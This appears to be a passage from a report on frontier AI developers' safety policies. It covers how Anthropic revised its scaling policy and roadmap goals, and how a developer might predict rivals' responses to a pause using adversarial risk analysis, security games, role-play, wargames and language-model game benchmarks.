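The test relies on reasons the company wrote itself, so the timing of the changes is also useful evidence. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders eight days before it first used its ASL-3 safeguards, when the stricter rule was about to apply. It narrowed the threshold for automated research on July 8, a week before the date when METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed it. But Anthropic declared only four months later that it had met the narrower threshold, so the change didn't let it avoid the threshold's requirements for long.

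A company can also leave an important change out of its changelog. Anthropic's changelog entries for 2024 and 2025 don't mention version 2.1's footnote about careless rivals, although the footnote became the main idea of the 2026 rewrite. A company's descriptions of the same change can also conflict. Anthropic said on its website that neither clarification in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but wrote in the changelog that one of them involved "some substantive changes". Outsiders who want to know what has changed should compare the full texts.

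Anthropic revised the policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect, about once every five weeks. Frequent revision is useful when a threshold is as hard to define as the one for automated research. But a rival or recruit deciding whether to rely on a threshold needs some idea of how long it will last. If Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, it can drop a rule just when following it would put the company at a disadvantage.

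### Fixing the procedure for revision

A developer can reduce this conflict between adapting and committing by fixing in advance how it will change its rules. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen call this planned adaptation in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), a survey of American health, safety and environmental rules. They found few programmes that both revise their rules when new knowledge appears and take steps to produce that knowledge.

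Air pollution limits are a good example. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its main limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. When the agency set its first limits on fine particles in 1997, industry disputed the evidence. Congress then funded years of further research, and a panel of the National Research Council set the priorities. The EPA used the results in later reviews. The agency has often missed the five-year deadline, but anyone affected can go to court to enforce it.

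Anthropic has set some of the rules for revising its safety policy, including who must approve a revision and when the company must publish it. But the policy has no timetable for reviewing its thresholds and no rule about what evidence would justify loosening one. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can't refuse a change, and no outsider can sue over a missed review.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to planned adaptation in that it has dates. Anthropic says it will grade itself against the roadmap's public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goals it had closed by October 2026.

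| Goal | Original target | Anthropic's own account of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29, with no further goal set |
| Estimate the cost of working on isolated networks | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
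| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Achieved by July 8 |
| Check that training follows Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave | October 1, 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on October 19 |
| Beat outside testers at finding flaws in its biological weapons classifiers | January 1, 2027 | Achieved on October 6, 2026 |

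The last of these is the most convincing success, because Anthropic set a measurable test in advance. Its automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the human testers had weeks or months.

The retired goal shows why it matters who judges a policy change. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against the constitution. It stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, which counts as a correction. It had also planned to test its arguments for the models' safety thoroughly, but admits that it did this less extensively than intended, which is a shortfall. It withdrew the goal less than three weeks after it was due. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it can't achieve it, but it is the only judge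 of whether that has happened.

The dates are still useful because Anthropic publishes them. Anyone can see that it postponed the work on isolated networks by four and a half months, and read its explanation that it had moved people to more urgent security work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz regards flexibility as the basic design principle of the whole policy since version 3.0. Outsiders can learn from such a roadmap what a developer is trying to do, but a rival can't rely on it as assurance that the developer will wait if it fails.

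A developer could come closer to planned adaptation by having an outside body grade its goals and by making its rules slower to loosen than to tighten. Suppose it promised 90 days' public notice before loosening any safeguard. If a rival was six weeks from catching up, the developer couldn't loosen its policy in time to stay ahead. It could still correct a bad threshold, but it would have to keep following that threshold until the notice period ended. It would also need an exception for emergencies, preferably with someone else deciding what counts as one. That person would need the power to refuse changes to the notice period itself.

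## Predicting how opponents will respond

A developer considering a pause needs to estimate how its rivals will respond. It could ask experts for the probability of each response and treat the answers like the odds of an earthquake. The US Department of Homeland Security took this approach in 2006 when it assessed the risk of terrorists using 28 biological agents, with experts supplying the probability of each choice a terrorist might make.

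In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council told the Department of Homeland Security to correct its bioterrorism risk assessment before basing decisions on it. The committee found mathematical mistakes and also rejected the basic approach. Terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans, whereas earthquakes strike regardless of how weak a city's buildings are. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also objected to the way the department counted repeated attacks, because all the assumptions would change after the first one. An AI developer's estimates of how its rivals will behave could go out of date in the same way after its first pause.

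Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, showed how treating an opponent like chance affects someone with a limited budget and several sites to protect. It is best to concentrate the money where it does the most good when the threat is chance, but to spread it to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site when the threat is an opponent.

Suppose a developer has six engineers to protect two computer systems. A failure of the first system would do 12 units of damage, minus 2 for each engineer working on it. A failure of the second would do 6 units, minus 1 for each engineer working on it.

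| Engineers on first and second system | Loss at first | Loss at second | Average loss if chance picks | Loss if a thief picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If accidents are equally likely to hit either system, the developer should put the whole team on the first. But a thief would then attack the second, so splitting the team works better against a thief.

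A rival developer may hurt a developer that pauses, but only if doing so serves its own aims. Predicting its response therefore requires working out what those aims are.

### Adversarial risk analysis

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposes a way to advise one side in a contest, such as terrorism or competition between companies. The analyst first describes the decision as the opponent sees it, then assigns probabilities to what the opponent wants and believes. Each combination of aims and beliefs has a best reply, so the analyst can work out how likely each reply is. The analyst then chooses the action with the highest expected value against those replies.

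In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua give the example of a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on every flight. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one kind of terrorist and a 20% chance that it faces another. It can only roughly estimate how much each kind would value a hijacking and how likely each thinks a hijacking is to succeed. A computer picks random values consistent with those estimates, works out whether a terrorist with those aims and beliefs would attack, and repeats this 10,000 times.

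Terrorists of the first kind attack in 84% of the trials and those of the second kind in 39%, so the overall probability of an attack is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. At that probability, using marshals has an expected value of 74.0, compared with 45.9 for not using them. The numbers are invented. With these payoffs, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attack is above about 31%, so the 75% estimate could be much too high without changing the decision.

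A developer could use the same steps before pausing. Suppose developer A thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival B mainly fears an accident and a 40% chance that B mainly wants the lead. Separately, A thinks B is equally likely to see the pause as genuine or as a show. A then estimates what each reply would be worth to B.

| B's main concern | B's view of the pause | Probability | Matching it | Ignoring it | Speeding up | B's best reply |
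|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Genuine | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Match |
| The lead | Genuine | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Speed up |
| Accidents | A show | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Ignore |
| The lead | A show | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Ignore |

B therefore matches the pause with probability 0.3, ignores it with probability 0.5 and speeds up with probability 0.2. Suppose these replies are worth 10, −2 and −6 to A, and that not pausing is worth 0. The expected value of pausing is

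0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−6) = 0.8,

so A should pause. If A had simply assumed the most likely reply, that B would ignore the pause, it would have expected −2 and kept going. Preparing for the worst reply would also have ruled out the pause.

But the result depends heavily on the 0.3 probability that B matches the pause. The next table varies that probability and holds fixed the ratio between the other two replies' probabilities.

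| Probability that B matches | Expected value of pausing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.83 |
| 0.20 | −0.51 |
| 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 2.11 |

Unlike the government with its marshals, A has little room for error. Pausing is a mistake if the true probability that a rival will match the pause is 20%, and few people could say with confidence whether it was 20% or 30%.

The breakdown helps A see which of its guesses matter. If the chance that B regards the pause as genuine rises from 50% to 80%, the pause is worth 2.48. If that chance falls below about 36%, A should not pause. A can raise it by letting outside evaluators confirm that A has stopped training. A has less influence over whether B fears accidents, but if A thinks the chance of that is below 50%, it is better off not pausing.

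A could also try to learn B's reply in advance, for example through private talks. If A knew the reply, it would pause only when B was going to match, which would be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, or 2.2 more than A expects without the information. But B might mislead A in such talks, since a rival that wants the lead would gain by promising to match.

### What the method can miss

The table assumes that B works out its best reply. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, point out that the analyst may not know what the opponent wants or how it makes decisions. Rios Insua, Banks and Rios (2016), in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, allow for opponents who behave randomly. If there is a 20% chance that B never analyses the pause and carries on with its existing plans, the value of A's pause falls from 0.8 to 0.24.

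Most of the games in earlier sections assume that the players know one another's payoffs. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic when opponents hide their aims. They also argue that game theory tends to favor expensive precautions because it treats opponents as more ruthless and calculating than they often are. They accept that none of their criticisms is decisive. Rios and Rios Insua acknowledge that the main objection to approaches like theirs, raised by the game theorist John Harsanyi, is that it is hard to say where the probabilities of an opponent's actions should come from.

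Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting adversarial actions using judgment decomposition-recomposition*, try to make those probabilities easier to obtain. They split the forecast into smaller questions about the opponent's decision, then combine the answers using a statistical model of how people choose between options. A's experts then have easier questions to answer, but may still have no good evidence about what B's chief executive fears.

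There is some evidence that adversarial risk analysis helps. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) reports a designed experiment in which a traveller chooses a route through a network while an opponent tries to make her journey harder, as with a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency. Using the method gives her an advantage. But the researchers chose the types of opponent, so the experiment can't show how well a developer would judge a real rival.

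An opponent can also learn from the choice it is responding to. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a government has secretly divided its defences equally between two sites and can openly move some of them before an attack. It believes the attacker thinks the first site is better defended, so it expects an attack on the second. The government's best move is to shift 15% of its defences from the first site to the second. This strengthens the second site without making the attacker change his mind, and raises the chance of surviving from 50% to about 63%. A larger shift would show the attacker that the first site was now the weaker one.

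A pause can also reveal information. B might conclude that A has found something dangerous, which could make B more cautious. Or it might conclude that A has a very powerful model and that B needs to hurry. A should therefore estimate what B will think after it hears about the pause, which may differ from what it thinks now.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Security planners sometimes make decisions at random because their opponents study them. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to put road checkpoints and when to send dog patrols through its terminals. James Pita, Manish Jain and colleagues describe it in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008).

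ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. The airport commits to the probability of a patrol in each place, and the attacker can learn those probabilities by watching. Suppose there are two terminals and one patrol. A successful attack is worth 6 to the attacker at the first terminal and 3 at the second, and any attack fails if the patrol is there.

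In this example, an attack is worth 6 at the first terminal and 3 at the second if the terminal is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker goes to the second and gets 3. If it guards the first terminal two thirds of the time and the second the rest, the attacker expects 6 × 1/3 = 2 at the first and 3 × 2/3 = 2 at the second. Knowing these odds doesn't help him, as long as he can't tell where the patrol will be on a given day.

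Like the airport's police, a developer with a published safety framework commits first and lets others respond. But an attacker can watch patrols for months and work out how often they visit each terminal, while a developer might pause only once in two years, so rivals can't learn from experience how likely it is to do so. The developer may also have a strong reason to abandon a pause, because continuing it could cost billions of dollars. The police have little reason to abandon their schedule after an attacker has studied it.

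The airport also has an opponent who gains when it loses. Rival developers compete for customers but would all suffer from a disaster, so A usually wants B to predict A's caution correctly. Randomising makes sense when being predictable helps the other side, but a developer that decided by lottery whether to pause would be harder to cooperate with. AI developers also have no natural first mover, so B may be revising its own policy while A waits for B to respond to A's.

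Security games fit inspections much better. An outside evaluator who can choose which training runs to examine, but doesn't have time to examine them all, can publish the odds of examining each kind of run and keep the actual choices secret. A developer that wanted to hide a breach would then be like the attacker at the airport, knowing the odds but not which runs would be examined.

### How many steps ahead people think

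To predict what B will do, A may have to predict what B expects A to do, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B. Rios and Rios Insua let the analyst stop this chain of predictions when there is no more information to base them on. The analyst then treats all the possibilities at that point as about equally likely and checks whether a different assumption would change the advice.

Level-k reasoning is another way to stop the regress of players predicting each other's predictions. A level-0 player doesn't think about the opponent. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on.

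In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), Rosemarie Nagel tested how many steps ahead people reason about each other's choices. Each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33 (level 1). Someone who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22 (level 2). A player who continues this reasoning indefinitely picks 0, which is the only equilibrium. The average first choice was about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, and hardly anyone chose 0. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong later found in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004) that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted many games. Banks and colleagues conclude from the experiments that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

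A company has more time and more analysts than a laboratory volunteer, so it might think further ahead. But Nagel's players also moved closer to 0 when they repeated the game and saw the results, whereas a developer gets few chances to learn how rivals respond to a pause.

Thinking further ahead doesn't always help. In the stag hunt from earlier, each developer does best by copying the other. If A assumes that a level-0 rival presses on out of habit, then players at every higher level press on too, and the same is true of holding back. A's prediction therefore depends entirely on its guess about the level-0 rival.

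In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both, so each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If level-0 drivers go straight, level-1 drivers swerve in response, and level-2 drivers, expecting that, go straight. A driver who misjudges the other by one level will therefore predict the wrong move.

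### Acting out the other side

A developer can ask people to role-play an opponent instead of reasoning about what it would do. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared the two approaches on six real conflicts in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute and an occupation of a museum by protesting artists. Some participants read a description of a conflict and predicted the outcome using their own judgement, and 21 game theorists also made predictions. Other participants role-played the people involved, and Green used their decision as the forecast.

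Predictions from unaided judgement were right 28% of the time, those from game theorists 37% and those from role-players 64%. Most of the role-players were students, so their advantage probably didn't come from knowing more about conflicts.

Role-playing also worked better than imagining the other side's position. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked people to think carefully about how each party would see the situation before predicting what it would do. Across nine conflicts, novices were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduate students 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

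These results are a reason for caution about adversarial risk analysis, which also relies on the analyst seeing things as the opponent does. But Green and Armstrong didn't test the full method. An analyst who writes down an opponent's options, aims and beliefs, then calculates its best reply, may do better than one who only tries to imagine being the opponent.

Critics questioned whether Green's first study was a fair test of game theory. It measured how well game theorists forecast from short descriptions, which is different from building and checking a model of each conflict. The studies also covered only six or nine conflicts, so a different selection might have favoured another method, however many people made forecasts about each one. Forecasters chose from a short list of possible decisions, so the studies didn't test whether role-players could think of a response that wasn't listed.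 Most of the conflicts involved a few people dealing with one another directly, whereas a developer's response to a pause may also depend on investors, engineers and a government.

A could still check its 0.3 estimate with little effort by role-playing. If three of ten groups playing B's leadership decided to match a pause, that would agree with the estimate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A would need more than 200 groups to tell 30% reliably from the 24% at which pausing stops being worthwhile. Even then, it would know only how often role-players match a pause, which may not be how often B would.

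### Wargames about an AI race

Wargames extend role-playing over many moves, with umpires who decide what happens after each one. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies, decide what to research and how to deal with one another, and see how the technology develops. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played over four years.

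One study of AI strategy games reports that races between players were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these came under strain. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

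These findings come from the facilitators' experience of running the games, not from a controlled experiment, and the game's rules influence the results. For example, cybersecurity will matter if the designers make theft easy, and cooperation will look wise if they make unsafe AI catastrophic. Players also don't have billions of dollars at stake, and they know the game will end that day. Green could compare his role-plays with what actually happened, but Intelligence Rising can't yet be checked this way because no AI race has finished.

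It would be a mistake to estimate the chance that a real rival will match a pause from how often players in a wargame do. Wargames are better for finding responses that planners hadn't considered. A developer's planners might assume that rivals would match a pause, ignore it or speed up, and then see the team playing a rival ask its government to seize the paused company's computers. They could add that response to their analysis, but they couldn't use the game to estimate how likely it was.

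### Language models as players

Language models can play thousands of games for the price of one human wargame. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios about AI risks. Each scenario is structured as a simple two-player game, such as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or Chicken. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. The model advises one side at a time, and the same model usually advises both.

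The models produced the highest combined payoff 61% of the time. They did so in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas, 57% of the stag hunts and 77% of the Chicken games.

The averages conceal large differences between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast 2% of the time. If A used one of these models to play the part of B, the choice of model could determine whether A paused.

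The wording also affected the models' choices. When they saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the story, they chose the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time. A model that cooperates in a scenario about autonomous weapons may not cooperate when given only a payoff table.

Cobben and colleagues then tested five ways to improve the results, including promises, contracts, penalties and payments, on six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of games with the best combined payoff by 31 percentage points. Contracts raised it by only 3.

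In Chicken, promises and contracts made the worst outcome, a crash, more common. Both sides went straight and crashed 6% of the time without them, 26% when the players could exchange promises, and 38% when they had contracts. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often went straight, and they crashed when both sides did this.

A promise to hold back has the same weakness whenever the developers' caution is a strategic substitute, meaning that more caution by one makes caution less worthwhile for the other. The more firmly developer B believes developer A's promise, the more B expects to gain by going ahead.

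The result for contracts is better evidence about weakly enforced agreements than about ones that bind both sides. The researchers described each contract in the text that the model read, but nothing prevented the model from recommending a move that broke it. Companies that broke a real contract would face a court or a penalty.

Cobben and colleagues also point out that their games last one round, give both players the same position, and have known payoffs. AI developers, by contrast, interact repeatedly, differ in strength, and keep secrets. The models tested were also older than the leading ones in late 2026, and a model's capability had little connection to how often it reached the best outcome, so it is hard to predict how newer models would do.

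Elif Akata and colleagues tested longer contests in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025). They found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in effect followed the grim trigger strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most people in the noisy experiments described earlier were more patient than that, so a simulation with GPT-4 might wrongly predict that a single false alarm would end cooperation between two companies.

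In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts and OpenAI models of the time play the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its actions. This is a serious flaw in a model meant to predict companies, because A most needs to know how a rival that fears accidents would behave differently from one that wants the lead.

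Models may have improved at predicting opponents' responses since 2024. A developer could check by asking a model to predict how rivals responded to past pauses that occurred after the model's training data ends. Very few such cases exist so far, and in most of them nobody outside the rival company knows what it decided.

Language models would matter more directly if executives asked them for advice. GT-HarmBench tests models as advisers, so its results apply better to that situation than to a company's own decisions. An executive who described a rival's pause in words might get different advice from one who gave the same model a table of payoffs.
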